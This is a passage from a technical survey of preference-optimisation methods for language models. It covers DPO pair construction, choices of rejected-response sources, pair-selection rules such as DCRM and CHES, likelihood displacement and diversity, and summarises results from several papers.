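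A pair can nearly stop contributing to training while the model is still very unlikely to write the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, while the model's usual answers have about −50. Training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 20 and lowers the rejected response's by 10. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 3, and the multiplier on the pair's gradient has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. The chosen response, at −180, is still one the model would never write, so training on it can help only if what the network learns generalises to other responses.

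Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a statistical argument for generating new pairs in every round. They represent each response by a list of numerical features and compare how much these features vary under the policy that generates the pairs and under the target policy. If the target policy's responses vary in some respect but the sampled ones hardly do, the labels carry little information about it. The coverage constant *C* measures the worst such mismatch, and learning needs more pairs when *C* is larger.

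A round with enough pairs moves the policy closer to the target. The new policy's responses then cover the target better, so the next round's pairs are more informative. Kim and colleagues proved that the total number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε grows like *C* ln(1/ε) when each round samples from the updated policy. For any method that samples only from the starting policy, it grows like *C*/ε² in the worst case. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the number of pairs under the first growth rate and multiplies it by 100 under the second.

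The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to rescaling. It also supports fresh pairs more than self-written ones, because the slow method in the comparison trains on the starting model's own responses, which count as on-policy under the usual loose definition. If another model wrote the responses, the bound depends on how well that model covers the target, and its coverage could be better or worse than the starting model's. Kim and colleagues also designed a way to choose responses in advance that needs only two rounds. Developers who can't generate new samples can instead give more weight to old pairs that resemble the current policy's output.

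### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses

Pan and colleagues tested small amounts of on-policy data with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but not DPO. They sampled rejected responses from the model and mixed them into UltraFeedback data. When the chosen responses were good, as scored by a reward model, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Doubling the share to 20% gave no further gain in either case.

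The effect on other tests was uneven. With good chosen responses, the 10% share raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6% to 56.7%. On-policy data did not make up for poor chosen responses. The quality of the chosen responses mattered more in these runs, as it did in the paper's other experiments.

A larger share can work too. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared a dataset's existing pairs, pairs sampled from the model, and an equal mixture of the two, using the same total number of pairs each time. In the UltraFeedback experiments, the same reward model labelled responses from both sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset.

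| Model | Prompts | Dataset's pairs | Model's own pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

Used alone, the two sources gave almost the same overall scores, but results differed between tasks. With Llama 3.1 Instruct, on-policy pairs gave scores 5.7 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval's mathematical prompts and 7.0 points higher on its coding prompts, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. These figures are rough because each category contains few prompts.

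Li and Khashabi considered whether the dataset helps only because many different models wrote it. They tried to get similar variety from Llama alone, by asking it for different answers or by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Asking for different answers gave a win rate of 21.4%, below the model's 24.4% before DPO. Temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave between 26.2% and 26.9%. The more varied responses also had much lower reward scores than those in the mixture, so variety did not help when it came with lower quality.

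They also trained on selected parts of UltraFeedback to see which pairs were most useful. Selecting the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than selecting those the model already gave the highest probability. Mixing the best 40% of the dataset with an equal amount of on-policy data improved on the unfiltered mixture. Evidently, a response isn't good training data just because it resembles the model's own output.

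### When the model writes only the rejected responses

A developer can take the chosen responses from a stronger model or from human writers, and only the rejected ones from the model being trained, as SPIN does. Pan and colleagues showed that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones as it trains, DPO becomes almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

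The derivation starts from the DPO gradient, in which σ(−margin) scales the push on both responses.

1. When β is small, the margin is small too, and σ(−margin) is approximately 1/2 − margin/4.
2. The constant 1/2 gives a push towards the chosen responses, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2, and an equally weighted push away from the rejected ones.
3. The push away from the rejected responses averages to zero. These responses come from π_θ itself, so their average gradient is the sum over all responses of π_θ ∇log π_θ. This equals the sum of ∇π_θ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.
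4. The remaining term, margin/4, slightly changes the strength of the SFT push. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Together these steps give

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss. Intuitively, a model can't lower the probability of every response in proportion to how often it produces that response, because the probabilities must sum to one.

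Pan and colleagues then compared this version of DPO with continued SFT on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% and SFT reached 35.8%, from a starting point of 12.7%. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and SFT reached 18.7%. Scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than one point. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected responses may have added a little, but SFT achieved most of the improvement without them.

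The cancellation in the third step requires the rejected responses to be an unfiltered sample. If a developer keeps only wrong answers, their average gradient is no longer zero. It becomes the gradient of the log of the model's total probability of answering wrongly, and moving the model's parameters in the opposite direction makes wrong answers less likely. In theory, then, a model's own verified wrong answers should be useful rejected responses, at least for the first step of training.

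### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested this on programming problems and found that smaller models' failures worked better as rejected responses. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each first went through SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which used another 24,248 problems. Each chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and each rejected response was a program that failed at least one.

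For a given student, the experiments changed only the source of the rejected responses. Some came from the student after SFT, some from the original Qwen model of the same size, and some from smaller Qwen models, which received no further training. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems, averaged over four sampled answers per problem.

| Student | Before DPO | More SFT on chosen responses | DPO, student's failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, smaller models' failures |
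|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 61.6–62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 66.7–67.5% |

The last column covers 18 combinations of student and smaller model. In all 18, training with the smaller model's rejected responses worked better than training with either kind of same-size failure. It also worked better than further SFT on the chosen responses, so the rejected responses contributed to the improvement. Generating them took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the estimated computation needed to sample from the original model of the student's size. Rejected responses from small Llama models also worked better than the same-size ones in all nine combinations tested, so the effect doesn't depend on the two models belonging to the same family.

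The gap is narrower on other measures of accuracy. DPO on its own failures lowered the 14B student's average accuracy from 60.2% to 58.2%. But when the student always took the most probable next token, its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four tries rose from 72.4% to 73.7%. With failures from the 3B model, that share was only slightly higher, at 74.0%. Much of the harm from using the student's own failures was therefore that its sampled answers became less reliable, possibly because lowering the probability of its most likely wrong answers spread probability over many alternatives, including other wrong ones.

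To check that the source of the rejected responses caused the difference, Cai and colleagues mixed sources at random. They linearised DPO around its starting point and scored each source by how far its responses move the first update towards higher accuracy. A mixture's score is the weighted average of its parts, so performance should rise as the better source's share grows. With the 14B student, they replaced the original 14B model's failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

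| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.73% | 61.58% | 62.04% | 62.67% | 63.28% |

The first quarter brought more than half of the total gain. Replacing the failures with those of Qwen's 3B model gave a similar rise, from 59.58% to 62.63%.

In a second set of experiments, Cai and colleagues tested which features of the rejected responses were useful. For each student, they took responses from the best smaller source and damaged them in stages. First, they paired the programs with different problems, renaming the main function to fit and checking that the program still failed. They then shuffled the tokens in these programs, which destroyed the syntax and meaning but kept the vocabulary of code. Finally, they replaced the programs with gibberish of the same length.

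| Student | SFT only | Gibberish | Moved and shuffled | Moved | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

Gibberish added almost nothing to SFT except with the 7B student. Shuffled code did better at every student size, although it can't demonstrate a particular mistake. Programs written for other problems did better still. They matched the original pairing for the 7B student, but for the 72B student they gave about half of the original pairing's advantage over gibberish. Some of the benefit therefore comes from general features of weak models' code, and some, especially for the largest student, from errors specific to the problem.

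For the three smaller students, the same-size failures in the earlier table did worse than gibberish, so they must have done harm. Cai and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. A poor attempt returns the smallest number, so the contrast with the correct program teaches the model to look for the maximum. A near miss, the kind of failure strong students tend to produce, finds the maximum but returns zero if every number is negative. Because both programs in that pair look for the maximum, the pushes towards and away from doing so cancel, and the pair teaches only that returning zero for such lists is wrong.

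The researchers also suspected that rejected responses are less useful when the reference model already gives them a high probability. For each student, sources whose rejected responses had a higher probability per token tended to produce lower accuracy after DPO, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, and the low-probability sources were mostly the smaller models, so model size could explain the pattern.

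To separate the two, they sampled eight wrong answers per problem from each source and selected the rejected response in three ways: favouring low probability, favouring high probability, or ignoring probability. They kept only problems where the three selected responses passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5B source, the 14B student scored 63.14% using low-probability selections, 62.39% using neutral ones and 61.88% using high-probability ones. Low-probability selections also beat high-probability ones for each of the other four sources, but only by about half a point.

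However, probability under the reference model can't account for most of the difference between sources. The low-probability selections from the original 14B model averaged a log-probability of −0.36 per token and gave 59.9% accuracy, while the high-probability selections from the 7B model averaged −0.18 and gave 61.5%. If low probability were the main advantage, the 14B selections should have done better. Something else about the smaller models' failures makes them useful, and Cai and colleagues found that gradient size, final margins and changes in the chosen responses' probability didn't explain the difference either.

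The findings come from tasks where a program can verify every label, and from students that had already been trained on a teacher's answers. Outside the main programming test, the results were less uniform. On 500 problems from MATH, the 14B student scored 83.2% with the 3B model's failures and 81.3% with the original 14B model's. But for the 72B student, failures from three of the four smaller Qwen models gave slightly worse results than failures from a model of its own size. A teacher wrote every chosen response, so the experiments don't test pairs in which the student writes both.

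### Pairs from several models in safety training

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test such pairs, and found that they gave the safest models. The researchers trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying the source of the responses. They tried 100 harmful requests on each model. GPT-4o graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the reply scored 5. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the models.

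| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's, paired with the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Larger open model's, paired with the model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Dataset's original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. Pairs written entirely by the model in training gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. But Wang and colleagues also used a simpler measure based on keywords, such as stock refusal phrases. On that measure, pairs from a pool of 11 models were best or tied for best for all six. The ranking of these two approaches therefore depends on how attack success is measured. Pairing a stronger model's response with one from the model in training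 did badly in most cases on both measures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. The student could therefore lower the loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style, after which the margins were wide and the pairs provided little further training signal.

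Nobody has identified the cue. In pairs that combined human-chosen responses with the student's own, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching the responses' relevance to the prompt. The labels may be part of the problem, because the students had already had safety training. Some of their responses were presumably refusals, and labelling by authorship marks even a good refusal as rejected. The approaches that used a reward model avoided this.

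Other models wrote both responses in the human-labelled pairs. Training on these pairs gave much lower attack success rates than training on pairs that put a stronger model's response against the student's own. Off-policy text is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which seems to require a consistent difference in authorship between chosen and rejected responses, unreliable labels, or both.

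All the approaches scored nearly the same on general benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. These benchmarks may be insensitive to this kind of training. In the programming experiment, pairing GPT-4o's solutions with a tiny model's failures worked well, which suggests that taking the two responses from different models does no harm in itself. Tests had verified that every chosen program in that experiment was right and every rejected one was wrong.

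### Predicting which source will work

A model's starting ability explains many of the conflicting results. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses or each model's own. A small judge model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one round of DPO. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the pre-DPO model's responses to the dataset's.

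| Model | Before DPO | Dataset's pairs | Own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the dataset's, and Phi-2 got worse. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a weak model seldom writes a very good response, so its own samples can't show it what the judge prefers. It first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once its responses are good enough, it learns more from comparisons among high-quality ones.

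Zephyr went through this change during the experiment. After a first round on the dataset's pairs, a second round on the same pairs added 3.0 points, while a second round on Zephyr's own responses added 12.5. The researchers also tried pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less varied than the dataset's. These pairs added 5.4 points in the first round and 8.6 in the second. They were off-policy for Zephyr but followed the same pattern as its own responses, so quality and variety explain part of the apparent effect of authorship.

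Developers can also use the measure in the table's last column to choose between on-policy pairs and the dataset's pairs. They sample two responses per prompt from the model, have the judge compare each with the dataset's two, and use on-policy pairs if the model's responses win more than half the time. Over two rounds with five models, this rule gave the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when the model's responses won 58% of comparisons but it still learned more from the dataset. The weakest models' win rates differed by only a point or two, so some of the 14 successes are weak evidence.

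The test is most useful when the same source will supply both responses. In that case, a capable model with a reliable judge will probably learn well from pairs of its own responses, particularly in mathematics and programming, while a weak model should start with a varied dataset. For open-ended writing, Li and Khashabi's results support keeping some off-policy pairs even when the model is strong.

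In both programming and safety, the student's own responses work poorly as the rejected ones when a stronger teacher writes the chosen ones. Cai and colleagues fixed this in programming by replacing the student's failures with a smaller model's, and Wang and colleagues fixed it in safety by having the student write the chosen responses too. Neither group tried the other's remedy, so it remains unclear whether the difference in remedies comes from the task or from having labels that a program can check.

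## Which two of several sampled responses should be paired?

Five responses to a prompt can form ten pairs, and 200 can form 19,900. The usual rule keeps only the pair with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. This pair has the largest quality gap, so the judge is less likely to have ranked the two responses in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues used this rule, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses it too.

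Pairing the best response with the worst works well when there are few samples. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and the reward model ArmoRM. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.8% before DPO to 31.9% with the best and worst of two responses, and to 45.2% with the best and worst of five. It reached 46.9% with 20 samples, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models in the study, another Llama and two Mistrals, didn't improve steadily with more samples either.

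### Why the very worst response is a poor choice

To find out which response in the pair caused the decline, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They picked seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset, producing 84 policies.

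In most cases, pairing the response near μ + 2σ with the one near μ − 2σ worked best. This pairing gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the usual rule with five samples. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ, two good responses that are close together, gave only 34.63%. None of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

The two ends are clearest in a repeat with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

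| Chosen response | Rejected: lowest | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% | – |

The problem was using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Replacing it with the response near μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 points in the first row and 11 in the second. The exact position between μ − 2σ and the mean mattered little, which fits Pan and colleagues' view that making the rejected response worse helps little once the pair has enough contrast.

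The drop at the far end is surprisingly steep. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 400 would on average lie about three standard deviations below the mean, only one standard deviation below the best position. But real scores are often skewed, so the worst responses may lie much further out.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Pairs of the highest and lowest responses produced the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked, but not the best model. They also argue that extreme pairs should provide little training signal, because the gap between the highest and lowest of *n* normally distributed scores grows roughly like 2σ√(2 log *n*), and the log of the logistic function flattens out as its input grows. This argument is loose, because the DPO loss uses implicit rewards, which start at zero, instead of the reward model's scores.

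A simpler possibility is that the worst of several hundred responses is often an anomaly, such as a garbled or broken-off answer. A model can learn to avoid such answers without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. Cai and colleagues found that very poor programs worked well as rejected responses, but this doesn't contradict the explanation, because those programs were typical of the small models that wrote them rather than the rarest failures of a capable one.

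### Best of all, worst of five

The position μ − 2σ is hard to find unless there are enough samples to estimate the distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest a rule that needs no statistics: take the chosen response from all *n* samples and the rejected one from a random five. Suppose a model writes ten responses and a reward model gives them these invented scores, in the order of sampling:

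| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The usual rule pairs response 8 with response 7, an outlier. If the first five responses are used as the random five, the new rule pairs response 8 with response 4, which scored 4.6. Choosing the response closest to μ − 2σ would have picked the outlier again, because the mean is 5.62 and the standard deviation is 1.71, which puts the target at 2.2.

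Five randomly chosen responses include the worst of all *n* with probability 5/*n*. That is one in two with ten samples but one in 40 with 200, so the rule avoids the worst response more reliably when there are many samples, which is when pairing best against worst does the most harm. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, rather than two. Judging by the table of 400-sample results, this difference does little harm.

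With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, performance rose similarly and then levelled off. Accuracy on GSM8K and three other academic tests didn't fall.

The gain is small for the computation it takes. With 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues reached 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3% on Arena-Hard. Their best-known comparison is with DPO results that other researchers had published for the same model, 48.2% and 35.2%, obtained by pairing the best of five samples with the worst. Their own five-sample run had reached only 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2, so part of the apparent improvement depends on whose baseline is used.

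Any rule of this kind needs scores fine enough to rank the responses. LLM-jp-4's judge gave whole-number scores, and the developers broke ties for the best response at random. On questions with checkable answers, the score may only mark a response as right or wrong, which leaves many possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), the model judged its own responses to choose among these pairs. The margin grew during training whether the pairs were chosen at random or by the model, but test results kept improving with it for longer when the model chose them.

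### A large quality gap and few other differences

Two pairs can have the same quality gap and still differ in how much else separates the responses. Jiang and colleagues reduced those other differences by editing one response into the other. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, instead look for suitable pairs among responses that already exist. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

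$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here *r*_Δ is the quality gap according to a reward model. The edit distance, *e*_Δ, is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and *p*_Δ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator stands for the differences the model should learn, and the denominator for all the differences between the responses.

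For example, suppose one pair has a quality gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 50. Its DCRM is 0.0075/451, or about 0.000017. Another pair has a gap of 0.02, an edit distance of 200 and a log-probability difference of 20, so its DCRM is 0.005/221, or about 0.000023. Pairing best against worst would select the first pair, but DCRM ranks the second higher. DCRM also tends to favour short responses, because edit distance counts tokens and short responses have fewer tokens to differ in.

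Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The quality gap alone correlated at 0.43, edit distance at −0.51 and log-probability difference at −0.55. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs. Their method, best-of-*N*² pairing, calculates DCRM for every possible pair of *N* responses and keeps the pair with the highest value. The table compares length-controlled win rates before and after this reselection, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

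| Model trained | Responses written by | Original pairs | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | The model itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | The model itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 24.5% |

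In the rows where one model wrote all the responses, the original pairs were the best and worst of five. These rows isolate the effect of the new rule, with gains between zero and about two points. The rows with two models overstate that effect because the original pairs contained a single response from each model, while best-of-*N*² selected from several. The reselected pairs therefore had a larger quality gap as well as a smaller distance.

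Huang and Goyal also removed one part of the measure at a time, using Llama 2's own responses. Without the quality gap, the rule picks the two most similar responses, and the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. Jiang and colleagues also got their worst results from the UltraFeedback pairs with the most similar text. Removing edit distance raised the length-controlled win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1% to 14.6%, so the value of edit distance in this setting is uncertain.

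### Likelihood displacement

There is also evidence that pairing similar responses can do harm. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, the fall in a chosen response's probability during DPO. They call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

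In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

This can happen because of how the network scores tokens. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and tokens with higher scores have higher probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

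Take invented vectors with two components, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how plain it is. "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, 0), so the step goes in the direction (−1, 1). Each token's score changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with this direction:

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

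When a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended. But because both words are negative and "Never" is more strongly so, the update shifts the model away from negative answers, and the probability of "Yes" rises the most.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let *H*_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and *H*_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

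$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, the researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores, and in the other groups they lost more probability as the score increased.

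Displacement was most harmful in an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out test prompts.

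The researchers solved the problem by filtering the pairs. They adjusted CHES for length, because a long rejected response tends to raise the score, and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, while pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high ones.

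These models had only two responses per prompt, so only one pair was possible. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got their safest models by pairing the best and worst of each model's own responses. This may be partly because sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one differs from the rest in the relevant way.

Displacement is also common in ordinary training, though often harmless. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 chosen summaries of Reddit posts during DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. After one epoch, a sizeable share of the summaries had become much less probable. A modified loss function reduced these drops in probability.

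Another remedy is to add an SFT term, which trains the model directly on the chosen response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 in a model trained with such a term, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The margin therefore came almost entirely from pushing rejected responses down, and the model still got worse at tasks unlike its training data. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

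### Whether the two kinds of similarity conflict

DCRM favours pairs with similar text, while CHES is used to avoid pairs with similar embeddings. These criteria are compatible because the two measures pick out different pairs. For example, two refusals can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common, while "it is safe to mix these cleaners" and "it is not safe to mix these cleaners" differ by one word and mean opposite things. Razin and colleagues also ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, but it didn't predict displacement. The chosen responses became more probable in almost every group, whether the paired texts were close or far apart.

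On the refusal data the two measures would probably agree. If the judge scores a response only by whether it refuses, two refusals have a quality gap of zero. Their DCRM is then also zero, however much their wording differs, so the rule would select a refusal paired with a compliant answer instead.

A CHES filter might still discard very lightly edited pairs along with the harmful ones. Two identical responses have a CHES of zero, which is the highest possible score if *H*_w and *H*_l have equal magnitude, and a pair that differs by one corrected word would score close to that. But the tokens before the correction can't cause displacement, because they contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the margin. Experiments on UltraFeedback can't settle whether the filter discards such pairs, because different models usually wrote its responses and few of them are near copies.

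A small quality gap between two responses does not mean that their embeddings are similar. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell as the gap between the two responses' scores shrank. They suggest likelihood displacement as the reason. That may be right, but two responses with the same score can have quite different content, and a narrow gap also makes a wrong label more likely.

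### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All these rules assume that responses are easy to score. If people provide the labels, a developer has to choose which pairs to label before knowing which response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. The information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one is 95% likely to win. The information also depends on how much the two responses differ in the features the model has to learn about.

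Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to make the best use of a fixed labelling budget. They generate many responses per prompt, then choose which pairs to label across all prompts together. A single matrix summarises how well the chosen comparisons determine the parameters that affect the final policy, and they proved upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall that both depend on this matrix. On film reviews and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, their method matched the performance of common alternatives with fewer labels.

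Selection was much less useful when the model generated new responses throughout training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a rule that picks the prompts where the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule didn't reliably raise win rates, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in Gemma 2B. Under two of the judges, a few bad runs with random pairs lowered the model's general benchmark scores by an average of 10 to 12 points, while selected pairs led to almost no loss. The rule may have been a poor one to test, though, because a large difference in implicit reward means the model already strongly favours one response.

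### Pairing for variety

Always choosing the highest-scoring response reduces variety, because training rewards only that response when several may be equally good. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, DPO raised accuracy on a single try by 4.8% compared with SFT, but lowered the share of questions the model solved at least once in eight tries by 11%. In creative writing, the loss of variety is a problem in itself.

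Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the pairs. Their method (DivPO) chooses the most unusual of the good responses and rejects the most ordinary of the bad ones:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response near the top of the score range into one group and every response near the bottom into another. A setting called ρ fixes how near, as a percentage of the range.
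3. Take the most unusual response in the top group as the chosen one and the least unusual in the bottom group as the rejected one.

A response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains words that are rare in the rest of the pool, or if another language model judges it unusual. With ρ at zero, the method pairs the best response with the worst. The threshold depends on the range of scores, so outliers distort it. With the ten invented scores above and ρ at 50%, the threshold is 4.5. The outlier is the only candidate for rejection, and the other nine responses, including the one that scored 4.6, count as good.

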